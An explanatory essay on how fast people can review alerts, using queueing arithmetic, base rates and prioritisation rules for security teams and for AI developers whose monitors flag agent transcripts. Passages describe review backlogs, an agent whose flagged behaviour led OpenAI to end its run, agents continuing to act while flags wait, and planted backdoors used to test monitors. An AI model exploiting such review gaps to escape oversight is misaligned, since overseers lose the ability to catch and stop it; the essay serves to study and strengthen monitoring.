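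Published figures for daily alert volume vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption in security teams, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000, but also cites reports of well over 10,000. How quickly analysts can review alerts depends on how closely they have to examine each one. In a user study for *SherAgent* (2026), a system that uses language models to trace attacks, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At that rate, an analyst who did nothing else for eight hours would clear 24 to 48. The security centre described in that paper still has hundreds of high-priority alerts a day after software removes duplicates, and 300 a day would fully occupy six to thirteen analysts.

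If alerts arrive faster than the team can review them, the backlog grows without limit. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review of AI output, calculates tomorrow's backlog as today's backlog plus new work minus the team's capacity, with a minimum of zero. A team that clears 50 alerts a day and receives 55 has 150 waiting after a month, so a new alert waits three days. After a year, more than 1,800 are waiting, and a new alert waits over five weeks. If demand keeps growing by a fixed percentage while capacity stays the same, the team can keep the backlog bounded only by accepting an ever smaller share of what arrives.

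Little's law connects the size of a backlog to the delay:

L = λW

Under Little's Law, the average number of alerts waiting or under review (L) equals the rate at which alerts arrive times the average time each one spends in the system (W). *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* gives the example of a supermarket open from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. If 1,600 customers come in during those 16 hours and stay half an hour on average, the shop contains 50 customers on average. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals and any order of service, and it is exact over a day that starts and ends with an empty shop. *Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory*, part of a textbook on MIT's website, gives a version for the queue alone, in which the average number waiting equals the arrival rate times the average time spent waiting.

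The law is useful because counting alerts is easier than timing them. If a team receives 40 alerts a day and usually has 200 open, it can calculate that each alert stays open for five days on average, without recording any review times.

### Why a nearly full team is already slow

Little's law doesn't predict how long the delay will be. For that one needs a model of how alerts arrive and how long reviews take. The simplest has a single reviewer and gives

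W = 1/(μ − λ)

The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that the reviewer takes alerts in order of arrival and never discards one. It gives a long-run average and applies only when the arrival rate is below the review rate.

Suppose a team works around the clock, handles one alert at a time and can clear 50 a day, so a review takes 29 minutes on average. The last column of the table applies the earlier race formula to a harm that occurs after 12 hours on average, assuming containment immediately follows review.

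| Arrivals a day | Utilisation | Average time in system | Average number in system | Chance that review beats harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 0.1 days | 4 | 83% |
| 48 | 96% | 0.5 days | 24 | 50% |
| 49.5 | 99% | 2 days | 99 | 20% |

Review time is the same in every row, so the difference comes entirely from waiting. If alerts arrived at even intervals and each took exactly 29 minutes to review, none would wait, even at 49.5 a day. But real alerts arrive unevenly. The team can't save an idle hour from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon, and once a queue forms, only spare capacity can clear it. Going from 40 to 48 arrivals a day cuts spare capacity from ten alerts a day to two, which makes the average time five times as long. A further 3% rise in arrivals, to 49.5 a day, quadruples that time.

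This makes staffing hard to judge. At 80% utilisation the team is idle for almost five hours in every 24, so a manager may reasonably wonder whether it has too many people. At 99% it is idle for only 14 minutes, but the average alert takes two days.

In this model, about one alert in twenty takes more than three times the average, or more than a day and a half at 48 arrivals a day. A queue this close to full capacity also changes slowly. At 49.5 arrivals a day, a team that started with nothing waiting might need a year or so before its average settled near two days, so its early figures would make the delay look much too short.

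With several people working separately, the formula is more complicated, but near full capacity the answer barely changes. If five reviewers each clear ten alerts a day and 48 arrive daily, an alert takes 0.55 days on average to clear, including the wait, compared with 0.5 for the single fast reviewer. *SARC* (2026), a proposed architecture for governing AI agents, uses the formula for several reviewers to estimate how long an agent's request waits for a human operator. If the expected wait is longer than the period in which someone can still undo the action, *SARC* calls the escalation "structurally too slow" and has the system refuse the action. It also points out that the escalation rule sets the arrival rate λ, so whoever writes the rule can't choose it without knowing the staffing.

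Some real teams plan to have almost no spare capacity. In *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) describe a security centre they studied with the US Army Research Laboratory. It normally received 1,919 alerts an hour and had enough analysts to inspect 1,920, a utilisation of 99.95%. Each inspection was a first look of about 15 seconds, which implies around eight analysts. Because every inspection takes the same time, the long-run average wait is only half an hour. But if one of the eight analysts is absent for an eight-hour shift, about 1,900 alerts pile up. With capacity for only one extra inspection an hour, the team would need nearly 80 days to catch up. The centre considered an average wait of more than four hours unacceptable. In the model, it could call in up to ten extra analysts in any hour, within a reserve of 28,800 inspections every two weeks.

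### What a surge does

Suppose a team can clear 50 alerts a day and normally receives 45. If 500 extra alerts arrive one morning, the backlog shrinks by only five a day, so it takes 100 days to clear.

The backlog takes 100 days to clear because new alerts keep arriving while the team reads the old ones. The team can read the first 500 alerts in ten days, but 450 ordinary alerts arrive in that time. Reading those takes nine days, during which another 405 arrive. The series 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … adds up to 100. In those 100 days the team reviews 5,000 alerts, nine-tenths of which had nothing to do with the surge. The backlog shrinks steadily from 500 to zero, so it averages 250, and by Little's law the average delay is 250/50 = 5 days. Reading the most urgent alerts first could protect some of them from the delay, but the backlog would take just as long to clear.

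The clearing time depends on spare capacity in the same way as the everyday delay does. The same surge would take 50 days to clear with 40 ordinary arrivals a day, and 250 days with 48. Temporary staff who could review another 45 a day would raise the spare capacity to 50 a day and clear the backlog in ten days, so a reserve of people who can be on duty within hours is far more useful than a slow hiring programme.

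Surges are common because alerts rarely arrive independently. One intruder who tries a stolen password on 200 machines can trigger 200 alerts. When a company announces a flaw in widely used software, many attackers try to exploit it in the same week. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (Gurjar and Camp, 2026) examined about 251 million alerts from 120 sensors on a US public university's network, recorded between December 2024 and February 2025. Critical alerts averaged 5.64 a minute but peaked at 1,225. All alerts together averaged about 4,309 a minute and peaked at 104,720.

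If arrivals were independent and came at a steady average rate of 5.64 a minute, the standard deviation would be about 2.4, but the measured value was 14.26. The paper's severity classes add up to more than its total, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but a discrepancy in the counts could hardly produce spikes of that size. When the arrival rate varies, the average wait is at least as long as it would be at a steady rate with the same average, so the earlier table probably understates the delays a real team would face. Gurjar and Camp argue that occasional surges, rather than typical volumes, cause the most serious failures in security monitoring.

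The number of alerts can overstate the work, since an analyst who recognises the 200 password alerts as one intrusion can deal with them together. But someone has to notice the connection first, and more than half of the alerts in the *SherAgent* data were of a kind the centre had not seen before, so analysts had no earlier case to compare them with.

Delay also does more harm when alerts surge during an incident, because they are more likely to be true than those on an ordinary day and the intruder is still at work. In the stolen-password example, less than a tenth of the loss can still be avoided after one day, but an alert at the back of a queue of 500 waits ten days.

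### Five thousand flags and fifty reviews a week

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of arithmetic to AI developers in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report that the safety organisation Apollo Research published in November. They imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company where people can process only about 50 transcripts a week, and write that clearing the backlog could take years. At that rate it would take about 100 weeks, even if the reviewers dropped all their other work. If 50 ordinary transcripts a week keep arriving and 50 is the limit, the reviewers have no spare capacity and the backlog never clears.

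But 50 is roughly the number of transcripts that people at Anthropic currently review each week, after software filters and summarises about 100,000 flags. Nobody has shown that it is the limit. An extra 5,000 flags would raise the week's flags by 5%, and if the filter let through its usual one in 2,000, people would see two or three more transcripts. The example works only if most of the incident's flags look serious enough to pass the filter.

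Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that reviewers, and the company as a whole, could plausibly work faster in an emergency, but they say it is unclear whether that would be enough. If each review took the 10 to 20 minutes that security analysts need for an alert, 5,000 reviews would take about 830 to 1,670 hours, or one 40-hour week for 21 to 42 people. A large company could probably find that many people, but they would have to be able to judge what an AI agent was doing, and an agent's transcript may take much longer to read than a security alert. The 100-week estimate illustrates how small the review team is relative to the number of flags, but it is probably far too pessimistic as a forecast of how long a real emergency would last.

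More troublingly, according to the report, agents could keep acting and triggering more flags while earlier ones await review. How fast flags arrive then depends on how long review takes. If ten agents each cause one flag a day until someone stops them, they add 70 a week, more than the 50 that people now review. But a reviewer who understands the problem after reading three flags can stop the agents and prevent new flags, and the remaining thousands can wait.

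### Automated readers can fall behind too

Human reviewers are slow and few, so a company can have software do more of the reading. It can start extra copies of a model much faster than it can train analysts. But each copy can review only so many records an hour, and a model that reasons at length before answering may review records more slowly than they arrive.

In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) tested this on 34 monitoring tasks. In each task, a language model had to detect a problem, such as a memory leak, from a running application's log, which arrived in real time in chunks of up to one second. An ordinary agent reads and thinks in turn, so new lines collect while it is thinking. The researchers' system, AsyncLLM, lets one process check new lines while another process of the same model continues to reason, and the two share a memory.

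They measured speed in forward passes, the steps in which a model produces its next piece of text, and recorded how much of the log had gone by before the agent answered. The results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the larger of two models, were as follows.

| Agent | Correct answers | Forward passes | Share of log events before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, answers at the end | 61.8% | 8,452 | 100% |
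| Sequential, can answer early | 47.1% | 6,641 | 59% |
| Sequential, can skip chunks | 26.5% | 3,686 | 66% |
| AsyncLLM | 55.9% | 3,837 | 55% |

AsyncLLM used fewer than half as many passes as the agent that read everything first, and it answered little more than halfway through the log. It solved 19 tasks, compared with 21 for that agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small test. Skipping chunks was about as fast but much less accurate. The pattern was similar with the smaller model, where AsyncLLM used 2,582 passes compared with 8,726 and solved 14 tasks compared with 16. Each AsyncLLM pass takes more computation because about two processes are active at a time, so total computation fell by less than the number of passes.

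All of these results depended on an extra paragraph in the prompt that told the model to consider only problems with resource use and to limit its reasoning so that it could keep up. Without that paragraph, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B spent its time on unrelated issues, fell behind the live logs and got fewer than 10% of the tasks right (three at most). The logs were arriving no faster than before, but the model reviewed them more slowly because it reasoned too much. A faster or more capable model might keep up without special instructions, so the failure is evidence that automated readers can fall behind, but weak evidence of how often they do.

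Software that helps people review can also lengthen the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team in which an AI system drafts an answer and a person checks it. Most checks are quick, but the person misses some errors, which take a long time to repair later. The average human time per task falls, but the average wait rises because each long repair delays all the tasks behind it.

A few long reviews can lengthen the average wait even when the average review time falls. For randomly arriving alerts and a single reviewer, the average wait before review is λE[S²]/(2(1 − ρ)), where λ is the arrival rate, E[S²] is the average of the squared review time, and ρ is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy. Squaring gives long reviews far more weight than short ones. Suppose 40 alerts arrive each day, the reviewer works around the clock, and every review takes 28.8 minutes. The average wait is then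 58 minutes. Now suppose that with AI help, 95% of the alerts take 10 minutes each and the other 5% take five hours. The average review time falls to 24.5 minutes, but the average wait rises to about three hours and 20 minutes.

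## Which alerts should people read, and in what order?

A team that cannot read every alert promptly has to choose which to read and in what order, which is difficult because harmful activity is rare. Suppose an AI developer has a million transcripts, 100 of which contain something harmful. Its monitor flags 95% of the harmful transcripts and 1% of the others. Reviewers then receive 95 true alerts and 9,999 false alarms, so more than 99% of the flagged transcripts are harmless.

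### Why most alerts are false

The monitor in this example sounds accurate, and many people would guess that a transcript it flags is probably harmful. That guess leaves out the base rate, the share of all transcripts that are harmful, which here is 1 in 10,000. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the three numbers:

P(harmful | flagged) = (0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0094

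False alarms, the second term in the denominator, outnumber true alerts by about 105 to 1. If the monitor caught all 100 harmful transcripts, true alerts would still make up about 1% of all alerts. If engineers instead cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, that share would rise to almost 9%.

Neglecting the base rate in this way is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to computer security. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be true, even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only one in 100,000 harmless records. At the same false-alarm rate, a more realistic detection rate of 70% would lower the share of true alarms only to 58%,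 so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson doubted that any detector could achieve such a low false-alarm rate. He also expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even if they had time to check each one.

His figures were assumptions, but later measurements are at least as discouraging. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams suppress false alarms, cites a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks accounted for 0.01% of them, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% from legitimate business activity that matched a detection rule.

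### What false alarms do to the people who read them

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network, and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise alerts when nothing has happened, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate, and he added that staff still had to look at every alarm.

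Most of those alarms were what some analysts call benign triggers, in which the tool works as designed but the activity is legitimate. One centre had a customer that sold a product called a "drop table". Those words are also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm. Analysts need to know about the customer's business, such as which company it has just bought or whether its offices close on Fridays. A more accurate detector would not help much with these alarms.

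Alahmadi and colleagues warn that checking such alarms all day can burn analysts out and eventually desensitise them. But an engineer at a firm that monitors other companies' networks said that most analysts are afraid not to report an alarm, so they pass many on to the customer, who then has to sort through them. The study is small, the researchers recruited participants mainly through their contacts, and most participants worked for security companies in Europe. It explains how false alarms might cause people to miss attacks, but does not measure how often this happens.

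The 2013 theft of customer data from Target, a US retail chain, is the best-known case of timely alerts that led to no action. The main public account is *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff wrote from press reports and published technical analyses.

Attackers entered Target's network on 12 November, reportedly with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had infected most of the company's payment terminals, and that day they installed software on a server to send out the card data. Target's FireEye detection system reportedly raised urgent alerts when they installed the software and again when they updated it around midnight on 2 December. Antivirus software had also pointed to the same server around 28 November. Data left the network for about two weeks, starting on 2 December.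 Target's executives testified that they learned of the breach on 12 December, when the Justice Department contacted them. The thieves took about 40 million card numbers and personal details of up to 70 million customers.

After the first FireEye alerts, Target had about two days to prevent any data from being exported, and acting later would still have reduced the loss. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's security team in Bangalore noticed at least one alert and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

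The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff suggested that employees might have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised alarms often. They were guessing, because they did no forensic work of their own and did not say how many other alerts Target was receiving. The case shows that an alert can reach people in time and still be useless, but it is weaker evidence that false alarms were the reason.

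### A more sensitive monitor, a longer queue

Many monitors give each record a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful records but also flags more harmless ones. Axelsson noted that a detector that flags everything misses nothing but has a false-alarm rate of 100%.

The extra alerts also delay the others. Suppose the million transcripts arrive evenly over 100 days, with one harmful transcript each day. Reviewers can clear 102 alerts a day and read them in order of arrival. The harm follows the recording by 12 hours on average. The detection rates are invented. The earlier formulas for queues and for the race between review and harm then give these long-run figures for each million transcripts.

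| Harmful transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Alerts a day | Average time to review | True alerts reviewed before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 21 | 18 minutes | 78 of 80 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 51 | 28 minutes | 87 of 90 |
| 95% | 1% | 101 | 23 hours | 33 of 95 |
| 97% | 1.2% | 121 | Grows without limit | 0 of 97 |

The monitor catches five more harmful transcripts in the third row than in the second, but the reviewers reach 54 fewer in time. The more sensitive setting leaves a fuller record for later investigators, but it is much worse as a source of warnings.

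Reading alerts in order of arrival causes most of the damage, because a strong alert has to wait behind all the weak ones that came before it. If reviewers read the highest scores first, the extra alerts from a lower threshold go to the back of the queue and barely delay the rest. A team that ranks its alerts well can therefore use a more sensitive monitor.

### Rules for the order

If people read alerts in order of arrival, nobody has to judge an alert before opening it, and no alert waits forever as long as the team keeps up. This works well when the queue is short or the alerts are about equally urgent.

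Most security tools also give each alert a severity level, such as "low" or "critical", and a team can read the most severe alerts first. This works if the levels reflect real danger and few alerts are in the top level. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested severity on eight sets of alerts already known to be true or false. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, which is 50% for a useless ranking. Severity averaged 72%, but the results varied widely. In a set of 51 true and 1,768 false alerts, an analyst who read the top 10% by severity would have found 7.7 true alerts on average, hardly more than the five or so expected in a random 10%. One likely reason is that people who write detection rules set the severity levels without knowing the networks where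 the rules will run.

When alerts lose value quickly and the team cannot keep up, it makes sense to read the newest first. In the stolen-password example, another hour of delay costs about $10,900 for a fresh alert and about $680 for one that is already a day old. The earlier team receives 55 alerts a day and clears 50. If it reads stolen-password alerts in order of arrival, within a month it is opening them three days late, when almost none of the loss can still be prevented. If it reads the newest first, it reaches about ten out of every eleven, most of them within a few hours, and never reads the rest.

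The rule works badly for slow threats, such as an intruder who plans to stay for months, because an old alert may be as useful as a new one. An intruder who knows the rule could also set off a stream of harmless alerts to hide the one that matters.

A more general rule is to rank alerts by the expected loss per hour of delay, divided by the hours the review takes. Scheduling theorists call this Smith's rule or the cμ rule. Suppose alert A costs $1,000 an hour until someone has reviewed it, and the review takes one hour. Alert B costs $600 an hour and takes 15 minutes to review. A scores 1,000 and B scores 600 ÷ 0.25, or 2,400, so B should come first.

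| Order | Loss from A | Loss from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B first | 1.25 hours × $1,000 = $1,250 | 0.25 hours × $600 = $150 | $1,400 |
| A first | 1 hour × $1,000 = $1,000 | 1.25 hours × $600 = $750 | $1,750 |

Reading B first makes A wait an extra 15 minutes, at a cost of $250. Reading A first makes B wait an extra hour, at a cost of $600, so reading B first saves $350. The same comparison works for any two neighbours in a longer queue. Whenever a lower-scoring alert is directly ahead of a higher-scoring one, swapping them reduces the total loss, so the loss is smallest when alerts are read from highest score to lowest.

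This proof assumes a single reviewer, known review times, and losses that accumulate at a steady rate until the review ends. Uetz and colleagues know of no model accepted in practice for predicting how long an alert will take to review, but rough estimates may be enough. B should come first as long as its review takes less than 36 minutes, which is more than twice the estimate.

Deadlines are a more serious problem. Suppose at 16:00 an analyst has an alert about the 17:00 bank transfer from the earlier example, and the review takes a full hour. The analyst has to start immediately, because even 15 minutes spent on something else would let the transfer go through. But a naive calculation of the harm from each hour of waiting would put the alert last, since waiting does no harm until the deadline. Teams need to handle such alerts separately, by working back from the deadline to the latest safe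 time to start.

### Reading related alerts together

All these rules rank alerts one at a time, although a weak alert often means little on its own. A crashed program, a new user account and a large outgoing transfer may each be harmless, but all three on one machine in one day suggest an intrusion.

Uetz and colleagues tested a method called risk-based alerting that uses such connections. It ranks an alert higher when many other alerts, or many different kinds of alert, appear on the same machine or account at around the same time. An alert also ranks higher if it is rare, irregularly timed or severe. The method needs no AI, and its average score across the eight sets was 92%, compared with 72% for severity alone. The set with the smallest share of attacks had 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones. The method put 43 of the true alerts in the top 10% of its ranking, while ranking by severity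 would have put 28.6 there on average. Seven of the eight sets come from test networks with simulated users, but the method's results were also among its best on the eighth, which recorded ordinary activity at a real company.

Grouping can delay alerts. The best version uses the alerts before and after each one to set its priority, so an alert may wait 30 minutes to be ranked. Using only earlier alerts removes the wait but lowered the average score by 17%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the lead time. An intruder can also avoid grouping by spreading an attack over several days so that its alerts never appear close together. And if analysts dismiss a whole group with one decision, one mistake hides every alert in it.

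Ranking alerts by a simple count can work better than using a more complicated method. *CT0* (2026), which describes an AI model built for security work, includes a test on 1.59 million alerts grouped by machine, type and five-minute period. Analysts with time to review a quarter of the groups would have seen 42.4% of the ones linked to attacks if they had read those with the most alerts first. With the AI model's ranking, they would have seen 6.0%, well below the 25% expected from choosing groups at random. The model had only the type of alert and a rough count to work with, so we can't infer much from this result about systems that can look for more evidence.

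### Alerts that nobody reaches

When a team receives more alerts than it can read, any ranking leaves some permanently unread. Suppose 10 urgent and 45 minor alerts arrive each day and the team can read 50. It reads all the urgent ones and 40 of the minor ones, which leaves five unread each day, or 1,825 a year. If the ranking is good, few of the unread alerts will be true. In the example with 44 true alerts, an analyst who read only the top tenth would leave about 8,300 alerts unread, and one of them would be true.

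Teams often close old alerts in bulk, or storage systems delete them, as happened to some of the FBI's unheard recordings. An intruder who learns which kind of alert nobody reads can limit an attack to actions that trigger only that kind. Teams can raise an alert's priority as it waits, so that it eventually reaches the front of the queue. This guarantees that someone will read the alert only if the team has enough capacity, and it delays newer alerts.

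A team can also read a random sample of the low-priority pile. If 300 randomly chosen alerts are all false alarms, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the alerts in the pile are true. A sample this size would reveal a badly broken ranking, but a pile of 10,000 could still contain almost 100 true alerts. If only one alert in 10,000 is true, a sample of 300 will almost always miss it.

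### A filter before the reviewer

A team can have software examine every alert and pass only some of them to people, instead of leaving the bottom of the queue unread. Suppose an inexpensive filter rereads the 10,094 flagged transcripts and passes on 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false alarms. Reviewers now receive about 586 transcripts, of which nearly 15% are harmful. But the filter also discards nine or ten true alerts that the monitor had caught, and the reviewers will probably never find out which ones.

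Human review also misses some attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) presents a simple model in which analysts recognise 90% of the true alerts they examine. When they review every alert instead of 12%, the chance of acting on harmless activity falls from 0.126 to 0.007. The chance of detecting an attack also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885, because analysts now examine every true alert and wrongly dismiss some. The figures are illustrative, but any second stage that can dismiss alerts has this effect.

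The most detailed recent test of AI as an alert filter is *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University. The researchers replayed records from a test network and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The agents could search the surrounding records before deciding whether to dismiss an alert or send it to an analyst. All used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, but organised the investigation in five different ways.

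The simplest agent, which made up to three searches before deciding, wrongly dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The four more elaborate agents dismissed more, up to 70.2%, partly because the agents treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. One agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one design, the check corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

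All five agents also missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their errors had been independent, only about nine would have escaped all five. Adding a second reader therefore helps less than multiplying the error rates suggests, particularly when both readers use the same model and the same searches. A human reviewer who reads only the filter's summary can miss the same attacks, because the summary leaves out anything the filter didn't look for.

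Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, that separates these roles. One agent investigates and proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents. On records of a different attack, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts because the investigating agent searched too narrowly and the other two, seeing the same incomplete evidence, agreed with its conclusion.

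These results probably overstate AIDA's performance. Its designers developed it after studying failures on the same 1,247 alerts, and no human analysts took part. Two types of alert also accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line rule that escalated those two types would have caught more attacks than AIDA with no false alarms, though nobody could have known that in advance.

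Attacks were also far more common in the test than in real life. AIDA escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At the real security centre where one alert in 10,000 was a true attack, the same rate would produce about 117 false alarms for each true alert. Analysts would read about 118 alerts instead of 10,000, but they would spend nearly all their time on false alarms, as Axelsson's arithmetic predicts.

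Evidence from working security teams is more limited. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, describes a ten-month study of 45 analysts at one organisation who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The most common purpose, at 31% of queries, was to understand a command, so the analysts used the model largely as a reference tool. The survey also covers a 2023 trial, run by Microsoft, in which 149 novices worked about 26% faster with the company's own security assistant. The participants were not blinded, and the results were not peer reviewed.

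Teams also filter alerts by writing permanent exceptions into their detection rules, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* reports that these accumulate and persist. An exception for a program can keep hiding alerts years after the company stops using that program. Unlike low-priority alerts, the hidden activity never appears in any queue, so sampling unread alerts will not find it.

### Pausing an activity until a person clears it

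A team can also let software pause suspicious activity as soon as an alert appears. The login session, payment or program stays frozen until a person reviews it. An intruder then gains nothing from a slow review, but people whose legitimate work the software has paused have to wait.

Pausing is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents in an hour exceeds the expected cost of holding up innocent work for an hour:

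p · H > (1 − p) · K

Here p is the chance that the alert is true, H is the hourly loss from letting harmful activity continue, and K is the hourly loss from pausing harmless activity. For the unfiltered transcripts, where p is 0.94%, pausing is worthwhile only if H is at least 105 times K. After the filter raises p to nearly 15%, H has to be only about six times K. So it makes sense to pause activity automatically on the strongest alerts and let it continue while people review the weaker ones.

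Slow review still wastes time, because it makes every wrong pause longer. In the earlier table, the monitor that flags 1% of harmless transcripts has an average review time of 23 hours. If every flag paused the work, the 9,999 wrong pauses would total about 226,000 hours. The stricter monitor, which flags 0.5%, would cause half as many wrong pauses, and they would total only about 2,300 hours because each would last 28 minutes.

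Organisations may switch off automatic responses that disrupt their work. Target's FireEye system could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had disabled that function. Alahmadi and colleagues describe this as a common choice, because most centres don't trust their tools enough to let them interrupt the business. A pause is easier to undo than a deletion, but stopping some activities halfway can also do damage, for example when a program is moving records between two databases. An attacker might also set off alerts on purpose to halt legitimate work.

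The designers also have to decide what happens to a paused activity if nobody reviews the alert in time. If the activity resumes automatically after an hour, an intruder only has to wait an hour. If it stays paused, users will press reviewers to clear the queue, and a reviewer who has just approved 100 harmless activities may approve the next one without looking closely.

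## How is time to review measured, and how can the figures mislead?

A team can tell whether a new way of sorting alerts gets people to the important ones sooner only if it records when each step happens. The fast version of the stolen-password example has six timestamps.

| Timestamp | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The intruder logs in | 2:00 |
| Flag | The monitor raises an alert | 2:03 |
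| First human look | An analyst opens the alert | 2:13 |
| Judgement | The analyst decides that the intrusion is probably real | 2:18 |
| Escalation | The analyst reaches a manager who can lock accounts | 2:28 |
| Containment | The manager locks the account | 2:30 |

In the slow version the monitor raises the alert at the same moment, but the analyst opens it three days later.

### Four common measures

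Security teams mostly publish intervals between these timestamps. They average the first three intervals below over many incidents and call the averages mean time to detect, mean time to acknowledge and mean time to respond.

| Measure | A common definition | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Action to flag | 3 min | 3 min |
| Time to acknowledge | Flag to first human look | 10 min | 3 days |
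| Time to respond | Flag to containment | 27 min | 3 days 17 min |
| Dwell time | Intruder's entry to a person's judgement | 18 min | 3 days 8 min |

Time to detect is the same in both versions, so a company could truthfully advertise that it detects intrusions in three minutes even if intruders spend three days in its network.

Organisations also start and stop these clocks at different points. Some count an intrusion as detected only when a person has confirmed it. The response clock may start when the activity is flagged, when someone first looks at it or when they reach a judgement. The R in MTTR, the usual abbreviation for this measure, can also stand for "repair", "resolve" or "recover", and the clock may then run until every damaged machine works again.

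The detection time for the Target breach depends on which events start and end the measurement. Detection took 18 days if FireEye's first urgent alert counts as detection, and 30 days if the measurement runs until executives learned of the breach. If it starts when the attackers installed the software that set off the alert, detection took almost no time. Staff in Bangalore noticed at least one alert, which would have ended the measured time to acknowledgement, but nobody stopped the theft.

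### Time-to-review-and-patch

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI developers report "time-to-review-and-patch", the total time from an agent's action to containment. It is the sum of three lags: from the action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to mitigation.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 shows how the figures can mislead. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI ended the run two and a half hours after that. The total was about 2 hours 48 minutes, and almost nine-tenths of it came after the review began. A company that published only its time to acknowledge would have reported three minutes.

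The definition still leaves some room for choice. In the OpenAI example, the second lag ends when someone starts reading, so the time spent reaching a judgement counts toward the third. Mitigation could mean ending the run or fixing the weakness that the agent exploited, and the fix may take weeks.

Adding up the lags also gives the right total only for individual incidents and for means. Adding up medians can give the wrong total. Suppose three incidents each take 62 minutes, with lags of 60, 1 and 1 minutes in the first, 1, 60 and 1 in the second, and 1, 1 and 60 in the third. The median of each lag is one minute, so a company that added the medians would report three minutes instead of 62.

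Pistillo and colleagues want governments to receive this figure because the public may be harmed if agents keep acting while a flag awaits review. Companies now disclose such information voluntarily, irregularly and by their own definitions. A sudden rise could warn officials that flags are arriving faster than people can review them. Officials might then consider an emergency or shutdown order, which two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would let them issue. The figure could serve as an alarm only if it reached officials within hours, because a quarterly average would show the surge long after it had ended.

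A company can shorten its review time by reading carelessly, and the measure covers only problems that a monitor has correctly flagged. The proposal therefore also has testers plant known faults in the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many the monitors or the human reviewers miss. If monitors flag 90% of the planted faults and reviewers recognise 80% of those, 28% are missed. The testers can also measure the delay exactly because they know when they planted each fault, whereas the start of a real incident is often uncertain.

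Other fields already use tests with known answers. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the testers already know. Apollo has run similar tests on monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might gain work if governments required such tests. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has yet published a comparable test of the people who review the monitors' flags.

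Tests with planted faults probably overstate how many faults reviewers catch, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Small tests also prove little. If a team catches all 20 planted faults, it could still be missing up to about 14% of such faults, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### What an average hides

Suppose ten alerts arrive on a Monday. Analysts read nine after 10 minutes and the tenth after five days. The median wait is 10 minutes. The mean is (9 × 10 + 7,200) / 10 = 729 minutes, or about 12 hours, although no alert waited close to 12 hours.

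If these are stolen-password alerts and the company responds to all ten, they are worth about $78,300 each on average under the earlier value formula. The formula gives $88,100 for the median wait, which is somewhat too high, and $14,600 for the mean wait, which is far too low. A warning of this kind loses nearly all its value in the first day, so waiting five days is hardly worse than waiting one, but each extra day raises the mean as much as the first.

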